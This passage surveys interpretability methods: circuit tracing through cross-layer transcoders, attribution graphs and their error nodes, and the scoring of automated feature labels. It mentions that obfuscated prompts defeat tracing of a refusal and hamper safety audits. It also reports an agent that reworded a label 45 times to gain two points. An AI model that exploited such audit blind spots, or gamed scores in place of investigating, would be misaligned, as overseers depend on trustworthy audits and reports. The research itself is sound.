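A dictionary entry can recur across seeds and sizes and still play no part in what the network computes. Circuit tracing looks directly for an entry's role in the computation by following how entries influence one another from the prompt to the output. Anthropic published the best-known version in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model of the time. Both papers trace circuits in a replacement model that stands in for the network, so their findings hold for the network only where the replacement model computes in the same way.

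### Building the substitute

Circuits are hard to trace through SAE entries because an MLP's nonlinear function lies between the entries of one layer and those of the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) avoids this problem by using transcoders, which imitate the whole MLP. If the attention patterns stay fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder entry on a later one is the first entry's activation times a constant weight.

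Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each entry reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's entries are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

The prediction of the MLP's output y(ℓ) adds up contributions from all layers so far, where D(k→ℓ) holds the directions that layer k's entries write at layer ℓ:

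ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

The first sum is the squared error over all layers. The second runs over all entries, and dᵢ is one long vector that joins what entry i writes at every layer. Because tanh rises with the activation and levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active entries.

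The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million entries, of which about 88 were active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million entries, of which about 235 were active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer network, the resulting replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original network predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, on which the two models would presumably agree more often. Still, an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and the transcoder soon receives activations unlike any in its training data.

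### Forcing a match on one prompt

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt and copy its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the denominators it uses to rescale its activations. At every layer and token they also compute the gap between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, y − ŷ, and add it back as a constant.

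The local replacement model then produces exactly the same output as the network. This isn't evidence for the dictionary, because even a transcoder that always predicted zero would give an exact match. The error terms would supply every MLP's entire output.

The attribution graph describes how this model reached its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active entries, the error terms and the likely next tokens. An edge from entry s to entry t has the weight

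A(s→t) = aₛ w(s→t)

where w(s→t) is the total connection strength from s to t along all the frozen paths between them. An entry's input, before its threshold applies, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so anyone who traces an influence back to an error node has to stop there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output, then keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes. People then sort the remaining nodes into groups, called supernodes, according to the role they seem to play on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried automated clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

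### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In their graph, a group of "Dallas" entries activates a group of "Texas" entries. The "Texas" group and a "say a capital" group then activate "say Austin" entries, which raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a memorised shortcut seems to operate alongside the two-step route.

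The grouping already discards information. One of the "Texas" entries responds to text about Texas law and government, a detail that is irrelevant to this prompt but might matter on another.

The diagram shows only groups of entries. The full graph also contains error nodes, potentially one for each layer at each token. If the MLPs at "Dallas" retrieve something about the city that no dictionary entry captures, the graph represents its effect on the "Texas" entries with edges from error nodes.

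Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. In an invented example, "Austin" receives 80% of its input from "Texas" entries and 20% from error nodes, while the "Texas" entries receive 70% from the token "Dallas" and 30% from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt, here 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose input is only partly explained. It is the average explained share of each node's input, here 80% and 70%, weighted by the node's influence on the output, or about 0.76.

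In one example, a graph from the 18-layer model for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" (answer: "telephone") had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph for the same prompt built with ordinary transcoders, one per layer, had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

Path length probably explains most of that gap, because some influence is lost at each step. On another prompt, influence took an average of 2.3 steps from the prompt to the output in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. Losing 20% at each of 2.3 steps would leave 0.60, and losing 22% at each of 3.7 steps would leave 0.40, close to the two measured scores. The cross-layer graph's advantage is misleading unless the network also takes fewer steps.

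Neither score applies to the diagrams most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour the final groups account for, because the groups often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as nodes for "this is a maths problem". Pruning alone can make a graph much less complete. On one acronym prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.58, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

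### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The papers acknowledge that the published examples are selected successes.

Frozen attention is one major cause of failure. In a simple case of induction, Haiku reads a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and it predicts "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but does not explain why the model attended to that token, because the method takes the attention pattern as given. Older methods could explain this, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a regression. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model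 copied the letter B from the option containing 1945, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct.

Error nodes cause a different kind of failure. Ameisen and colleagues examined Haiku's refusal of a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had activated the refusal entries. The transcoder had presumably seen little text of this kind in training. This is a problem for safety audits because people who want to evade safeguards have reason to write unusual prompts.

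### Whether larger dictionaries remove the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence that residual error doesn't consist only of features that the dictionary was too small to hold, so a larger dictionary might not remove all of it. They studied SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and tried to predict each error vector from the original activation with a linear map.

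A linear map can read off any feature that has its own direction, so the error that such a map can predict may well contain features the dictionary has not yet learned. About half of the error vector was predictable, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, with 70% to 95% of the variance in size explained. Engels and colleagues also found that large dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones. A prompt that a small transcoder handles badly may therefore remain difficult for a much larger one.

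The unpredictable remainder, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in middle layers of the two Gemma models as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries stayed the same. Total error fell, but towards a nonzero minimum. In other layers nonlinear error shrank somewhat as dictionaries grew, and allowing more entries to be active also reduced it. Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts separately. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its entries scored about five percentage points lower on automated labelling tests. These modest differences fit the claim that nonlinear error contains fewer missing features, but hardly show that it contains none.

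The nonlinear part also affects the network's predictions. When Engels and colleagues restored each part of the error, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Transcoder error may follow a different pattern from SAE error. Ameisen and colleagues found that the error fell as they enlarged the dictionary for the 18-layer model, with about the same number of active entries. The graph scores also improved, but with diminishing returns. Even a transcoder with no error on its training data would leave a more basic problem unsolved.

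### The right output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output without computing it the way the MLP does, just as two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Olah (2025) gives a minimal example of this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which he presents as preliminary. The risk is lower for SAEs because they only describe what an activation contains.

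His network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It needs two neurons per number, where ReLU is the function that sets negative values to zero:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra entry that activates on p and writes out the whole answer, and the ordinary entries for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer activate on p. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because one active entry replaces three, which cuts the penalty on p to about a third. The transcoder has memorised p, although the network itself does not treat p differently from other inputs.

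A circuit traced through that entry would be wrong, and the entry's error could never show it. All three inputs feed the memorised entry, which feeds all three outputs, so the graph implies that lowering x₂ would weaken y₁. In the network, however, y₁ depends only on x₁.

Olah argues that such divergence has limits, since each transcoder must match the network's state after every layer. A sorting program that had to match another program's memory after every step would probably have to use the same algorithm. He also tried penalising the transcoder for responding differently from the MLP to small changes in the input. In the toy model, this removed the memorised entry but left some ordinary entries slightly distorted.

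The step-by-step limit is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because their entries can write to later layers directly. The loss is also lower when one entry writes to several layers than when separate entries do. An entry that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length ‖dᵢ‖ of √4 = 2, whereas four separate entries would have a total of 4. The levelling-off of tanh favours the shared entry further. This is deliberate, since networks often repeat or amplify the same information over many layers. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of seven "Copenhagen" entries in a row, which the cross-layer graph reduced to entries in the first layer. In the per-layer graph, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" entries also reinforced each other in turn. The cross-layer graph lost this pattern, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method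 would hide it if the network does it too.

The same incentive applies when a later layer computes something new. For example, a network might check whether a differs from b and c differs from d by making the two comparisons in its first layer and combining them in its second. A cross-layer transcoder can instead give each combination of inputs that passes both checks its own first-layer feature, which writes the final answer directly into the second layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that this kind of shortcut occurs in a Boolean toy model and that common sparsity penalties can favour it. On the Dallas prompt, such a shortcut would leave Texas out of the graph even if the network used Texas as an intermediate step.

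The evidence from real language models is weaker, because nobody knows the true circuits. The same paper reports that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes support sharply different accounts of one behaviour. In one case, Gemma 2 2B completed a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The graph built with per-layer transcoders suggested that the model relied heavily on general grammatical machinery, while the cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation. Either account could be wrong. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems.

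### What interventions can catch

Anthropic's researchers reply that a graph is a hypothesis to be tested by changing the original network. Such a test would expose Olah's memorised entry, because setting x₂ to zero does not change y₁. The Dallas graph passed several such tests. Suppressing the "Dallas" entries weakened the "Texas" entries and led Haiku to name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led it to answer with something other than a capital. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" activity with "California" activity from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They had fixed their labels and groups before seeing these results.

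The Sacramento result is strong evidence that something like an intermediate state matters to the answer. Other tests are less demanding than they look, because during an intervention the researchers hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer. Direct effects on entries up to that layer then match the graph automatically, so only later, indirect effects and the final answer can contradict it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to the final answer. They also typically chose the layer range that produced the largest effect, and they often had to push entries to negative multiples of their normal activity before the output changed much. They suspect such large changes were needed because the entries capture the mechanisms incompletely.

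Broader tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one entry on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first entry off. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the network, then compared the responses. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. Errors in the size of the response were worse for larger dictionaries, so better reconstruction evidently did not guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

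Interventions are also bad at finding steps that a graph omits. If the network computes A, then B, then C, and the graph shows only A leading to C, suppressing A will weaken C just as the graph predicts. Nobody will test B unless another method suggests it. Interventions are therefore a good check for false links but not for such shortcuts, which are the errors that cross-layer transcoders seem most likely to make.

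### Language models that read the graphs

Reading a graph by hand can take one or two hours, so grouping its entries was an obvious task to automate. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs, including their error nodes, for any model with suitable transcoders. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) applies it to Gemma 2 2B with per-layer transcoders and uses GPT-5 mini to group the entries. GPT-5 mini first describes each entry from five example texts and the words the entry promotes. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential entries, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups. Annotating a small graph costs about five cents, and a dense one about 60 cents.

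Patel and colleagues compared these groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs by having a language model describe each group and then take two tests. In the first, it had to pick which one of ten entries belonged to the group. In the second, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated the group's entries.

| Groups | Entries identified | Texts identified |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
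| Automated, top 50 entries | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automated, all entries | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The pipeline's lead on the first test is unsurprising, because it forms groups from the same sort of descriptions that the test uses. On the second test, which relies on the texts themselves, it only roughly matches people. Neither score includes error nodes, so a graph in which most of the influence came from error nodes could still score perfectly on both tests if its few remaining entries formed tidy groups.

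Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on 100 questions like the one about Dallas. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. People checked the other three graphs and found that the pipeline had missed the relevant entries in two, while the third contained none. Suppressing the groups it found lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activity raised it. GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and the likely answers, so it could have supplied "Texas" from its own knowledge. It was instructed to take names from the descriptions, and it did not invent a group for the graph that had no relevant entries, though that is a single case.

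These graphs were heavily pruned, to nodes that carry about 40% of the influence on the output. Finding Texas among them is useful, but it doesn't explain the other 60%. The pipeline also ignores the edges between entries, and it is instructed to produce a cohesive graph and drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning. This is sensible for producing a clear diagram but poorly suited to noticing that a dictionary has divided the computation wrongly, since the entries that don't fit an explanation are among the best clues. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about. People also label entries too broadly. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought an entry for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5.

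Other systems group entries by what they do. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) compares how entries respond to a set of related prompts written by a language model. The method analyzes only the finished graph, so it relies on the same dictionary and misses whatever the dictionary missed. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters units that respond to the same input words and push the output in the same direction. Its units are the network's own neurons, so it needs no dictionary and leaves no error nodes. But it discards neurons whose contribution falls below a threshold, and it scores clusters and descriptions only on the neurons it keeps.

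Arora and colleagues show how interventions can correct an automated label. They studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about pills. The system labelled one cluster of 51 neurons "urgent medication reminders". Switching the cluster off eliminated the harmful answers, but Arora and colleagues concluded that it seemed to be responsible for following instructions in general. An automated auditor that took the intervention's success as confirmation of the label would have reported a medical circuit.

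Patel and colleagues also searched without a target. Their pipeline annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, and GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each one was. They used the ratings to narrow them to ten, and human reviewers found two of those interesting. In one, the text "the highway begins to follow the North" activated river entries before the model wrote "Fork". The model then wrote "of the Flathead River", and Patel and colleagues suggest that it was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a river, so a simple association between the words could produce the same graph.

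Automated readers could take account of error nodes with almost no extra computation. The completeness and replacement scores can be calculated without a language model, and Ameisen and colleagues already use them to flag prompts that their method handles badly. A search like this one could discard graphs with low scores before rating the rest. It could also look for shortcuts by building each graph with both kinds of transcoder and sending people the prompts on which the two accounts differ. Patel and colleagues have begun a related comparison between transcoder entries and neurons on the 100 capital-city questions.

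## Language models that label features and grade the labels

Language models write short descriptions of dictionary entries, since nobody could label millions of entries by hand. Programs that group the entries in a circuit work from these descriptions. A model then grades the descriptions, and researchers use the average grade to compare dictionaries. The comparison is the risky step, because a description can fit an entry well even if the network doesn't use that entry.

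### From activating texts to a score

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline behind Delphi. The pipeline runs the network over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each feature is active. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and writes a short description. A grader then tests the description on other excerpts.

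Three versions of this test are common. In simulation, the classical version, the grader predicts the entry's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In detection, the grader judges which texts activate the entry. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Detection and fuzzing often use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive cases accepted and the share of negative cases rejected, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

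EleutherAI, the research group that developed Delphi, gives the example of an entry that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test texts are "Please don't stop the music", "They won't stop calling me" and "The bus will stop here". For fuzzing, the correct marks fall on the first two "stops", and the incorrect ones on "music" and "calling". A grader that applied each label perfectly would produce these scores:

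| Label | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "stop" | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Only the sentence about the bus counts against the label "stop", and a real test would probably not include it. The pipeline randomly draws texts on which the feature is inactive, and few of them contain "stop", so the detection score would be close to 1. EleutherAI acknowledged in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a label is too broad.

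### What labels and grades cost

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation scoring for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 label and grade all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI, where they worked, reported that just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Leo Gao, a team member, found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that GPT-4's labels were too broad.

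SAE entries later scored much better than neurons, and the price of interpreting them fell. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 entries would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. But grading labels still costs far more than writing them, even when a machine does both. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing a million labels costs about $200. Grading them by detection with Llama, on 100 texts each, would cost about $5,900, or about 30 times as much, and simulation would cost between $36,000 and $187,000.

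The models' grades roughly agree with people's judgments of whether a label fits. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels described particular texts. The rank correlation between these ratings and the grades was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### Labels for networks that had learned nothing

If high scores showed that a dictionary had found learned features, they should fall when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models. They used five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream of each model and of three random counterparts:

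- Fully re-randomised: random numbers with the same mean and variance replace every weight matrix, including the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input.
- Re-randomised except for embeddings: the trained embeddings stay, and so does the matrix that turns the final activations into predictions.
- Step 0: the weights are those that the Pythia model had before its training began.

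The paper also includes a control that should fail. It uses the trained network but gives each token a new random vector every time it occurs, so two occurrences of "cat" enter the network as different vectors.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 entries from each SAE and graded the labels, mainly by fuzzing. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the grader ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection and measures of reconstruction gave similar results. Heap and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated parts of the experiment with ten times as much SAE training text and with dictionaries of other sizes.

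In this experiment, the dictionary trains normally, but the network has no learned features for it to find. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and randomised part of the dictionary.

Heap and colleagues print a random sample of entries with their individual scores. In layers 0 to 16 of the largest model, ten entries from the trained network average 0.92, ten from the network with random weights and trained embeddings average 0.83, and ten from the control average 0.51. Ten entries are too few to show whether the trained network really scores higher than the other network, but both clearly score far above the control.

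The gap between the scores of trained and random networks narrowed as models grew. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks. A researcher who validated the scores on small models could therefore have trusted them too much on large ones.

The trained and random networks also differed in the kind of entry they produced. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activity spreads over different tokens. Entropy is near 0 when one token accounts for almost all of the activity. It grew with depth in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. At layer 16, one entry from a random network responds to "record" and has an entropy of 0.001 and a fuzzing score of 0.969. One from the trained network responds to numbers used as identifiers,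 such as those in street addresses, and has an entropy of 0.414 and a fuzzing score of 0.957. The scores are almost equal, although only the second entry groups different tokens under one idea.

### Why a random network has describable entries

Text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the words in the language. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few directions from a list D, with coefficients z and a little noise ε. A random matrix W then turns it into

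Wx = W(Dz + ε) = (WD)z + Wε

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the coefficients z stay the same, so they are still sparse. An SAE can learn the new directions, and the entry for "record" will still be active on "record". The control lacks this structure because its tokens have no consistent vectors.

The equation covers one linear step, but a transformer also has nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random MLPs may even make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine whether random transformers mostly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

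Heap and colleagues accept that the SAE may have worked correctly, since the random network does carry the word "record" forward. They do not claim that SAEs on trained networks fail to find learned features. The label "record" is true of the entry, but its high score does not show that training produced the feature or that the network used it to predict anything.

### High scores for wrong labels

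Some of the printed labels are not true of their entries. One entry in the random network responds to the ends of words such as "haunted", "vaunted" and "undaunted". Llama's label for it describes the token "ol", often in a suffix position, and scored 0.926. In the trained network, an entry that responds to names such as Kreiger, Kreikas and Kreep has a label about words starting with "Re" that indicate repetition, return or renewal. That label scored 0.961. The grader may have used the mention of suffixes in the first label and the letters "re" in the second, while the rest of each label did not lower the score.

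Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well a rule could do at fuzzing without any label. He used 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 entries of a GPT-2 dictionary, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary entries. The code that chose the marks gave incorrectly marked texts 3.6 marks on average and correctly marked texts 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was told how many the incorrect texts had, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. A rule that wasn't told this number also beat the language models on 500 new entries, by 0.902 to 0.844.

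This doesn't show that the models were counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.50, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. In a simulation test on fresh text, a commercial decision model called Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was evidently using the labels. The control in the experiment by Heap and colleagues is also evidence against mark counting, since a grader that relied on the marks would probably have scored well there too. Chen's result is mostly a reason to compare a fuzzing score, even one that sounds as good as 0.84, with what a rule that ignores the label can score on the same items.

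Individual scores are also noisy. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE. For simulation on a small Pythia model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring entries on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best on another. Averages over many entries were much steadier, so this noise has little effect on the comparison of trained and random networks. It matters more to an auditor who picks a few entries because their labels scored well.

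### What a different judge would fix

The grading is circular in four separate ways, and replacing the judge deals with only one.

The most obvious form of circularity is that one model often writes and grades the labels. Heap and colleagues used Llama for both tasks. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who built the agent in *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 for both. A model might interpret a vague phrase the same way when it grades as when it writes. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, add that a high score may reflect the grader's skill at matching patterns. A grader from another model family would help with the problem of shared interpretation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels and test the other's. But using one model for both tasks may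 be the least serious form of circularity, since Paulo and colleagues found that Llama and Claude gave the same labels similar ranges of detection and fuzzing scores.

A new judge would not help if the test texts come from the same part of the activation range as the texts used to write the label. Strong activations often look tidy, but Parkhamchuk and Payne report that weaker and much noisier ones make up more than 98% of all activations. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples became less accurate on weaker ones, which a test limited to strong examples would miss. The remedy is to draw test texts from the whole range and include near misses, such as texts that activate an entry with a similar direction but not the one being tested.

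Some metrics give high scores to labels that are too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of the neuron's active pictures that a label covers, is perfect for "animal", which is too broad. Precision, the share of the label's pictures that activate the neuron, is perfect for "dog", which is too narrow. The paper introduces two sanity checks, which make a correct concept too narrow or too broad and test whether the score falls. Of 18 metrics, five passed both: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision–recall curve. AUROC failed, and so did correlation computed on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, the usual sample for simulation.

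AUROC can be misleadingly high for entries that are rarely active. Suppose an entry is active on 100 texts in a million, and its label fits those 100 and 900 others. With yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is 0.9995, even though the entry is active on only one in ten of the texts the label fits. F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.18.

The writer and the grader also share human concepts. If a network tracked some regularity for which people have no word, the writer would offer the nearest familiar idea, the grader would apply it, and the label would get a mediocre score. That score would be fair, but developers who select dictionaries by their scores would then favour entries that match words. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that labels scored higher for entries tied to a single token. The best label from any method averaged 91.6% where one token accounted for at least half of an entry's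 activity, and 76.7% where no token accounted for a tenth. Changing the grader would probably not help, because another company's model would have learned from much the same human text, and a person would rely on human concepts about as much.

Finally, the score measures how well a description fits the unit, not whether the unit matters to the network. Even a perfect judge with perfectly chosen texts would give the "record" entry a high score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treated the GPT-4 labels from Bills and colleagues as claims that a neuron carries a concept's influence on the output, and tested them by intervening on the neurons. Even the labels with the highest GPT-4 confidence showed little or no causal effect, and they also had high error rates as descriptions of the input.

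### The first fifty entries of a Gemma dictionary

Before they built their agent, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels by hand for the first 50 entries of an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They wrote their own label for each entry and judged Delphi's on accuracy and readability. Nineteen of the 50, or 38%, failed:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input although the entry seemed to be about the model's next word.
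- Two were factually wrong. One entry responded to tokens ending in "u", but its label described "short substrings".
- Three were unclear or too long. One took 89 words to describe what Parkhamchuk and Payne put in 14.

The 38% failure rate overstates how many labels were false, since the last three failures were bad writing and some of the first seven were presumably only imprecise. With 50 entries, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 53%. Still, 14 of the 19 failures concern the scope of a label or the kind of role it describes, and the standard scores measure both poorly.

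The agent had tools aimed at each type of failure. It could look at weak activations, write texts to refute its hypothesis, amplify an entry while the model wrote, and save observations for later. It did better on some entries that Delphi had got wrong. For example, it recognised that one entry responds to nouns related to television, where Delphi had named the preposition "on". The agent's labels were also usually shorter and easier to read than Delphi's.

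The agent's scores were still no better than Delphi's. The human experts' 58% was their detection score alone, and they averaged 67.6% over three tests. The agent rarely used its most relevant tool, which amplified an entry to show its effect, because a label describing output earned no credit on detection or fuzzing. On one entry it tried 45 rewordings to gain two points, without investigating further. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several labelling strategies and keeping the highest-scoring result.

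Expert labels can score well below Delphi's. For one entry, an expert wrote that it responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. For another entry, an expert identified that it anticipates a word related to applications. That label scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's.

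These examples weaken the inference that poor dictionary entries limit the scores, because a grader that penalises fuller descriptions would produce the same limit even if the entries were perfect. One human label that had held up in manual tests scored below chance. Checking labels this way is also expensive. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per entry, so a million entries would cost at least $390,000, compared with about $200 for one-shot labels.

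### Grading a label by the unit's effects

The seven labels that missed an entry's role in the output need a different kind of test. EleutherAI describes an entry that is active on unrelated function words and punctuation, in which Llama could at first find no pattern. But the entry had the simple effect of making "she" and "her" more likely, and describing that effect explains the entry better than any description of the input alone.

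Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed intervention scoring. They amplify an entry while the network writes, and a grader estimates how probable the label is after reading the result. The score is the average gain over text written without the intervention:

S = E[log p(label | altered text)] − E[log p(label | normal text)]

If amplifying an entry raised the probability of the label "words about reputation" from 0.1% to 1%, the score would be the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. Amplifying an entry strongly enough could make the network repeat a single word, which would be trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the network's predictions by the same amount.

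In Gemma 2 9B, entries from a trained SAE scored higher than entries from a random one, and real labels scored higher than shuffled ones. Fuzzing and intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated, so some entries that seem meaningless when judged by their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. A pipeline that discarded entries with low fuzzing scores would lose these entries.

A more recent agent, DAFI, describes both the inputs that activate an entry and the entry's effects on the model's output. In tests on 100 entries reported in *From Input to Output* (2026), its descriptions of effects scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method based on which words an entry makes more likely. Its descriptions of inputs scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, another agent. Language models judge part of the score for effects, so the questions about shared judges and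 shared concepts apply here too.

Intervention scores would probably fall sharply on a random network, because it cannot write text containing a recognisable concept. This makes them a better test of whether an entry relates to what the network learned. They are less useful for deciding whether the entry is one of the network's own units. In the editing test by Korznikov and colleagues, dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to random starting points changed the model's answers about as successfully as fully trained ones.

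## Interpretability agents graded against published circuits

Researchers grade feature labels by how well they predict activations. For a few circuits, they can use a standard that seems more reliable, because human experts have already published explanations of them. The experts identified the attention heads and MLP layers that matter for one narrow task and described what each contributes. To grade an agent by replication, researchers give it the same model and components and check whether it arrives at the same descriptions. Heads and MLP layers are part of the network's architecture, so a badly trained dictionary doesn't affect them. But the experts still had to decide that a whole head was the right unit and which heads to include.

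### An agent on six known circuits

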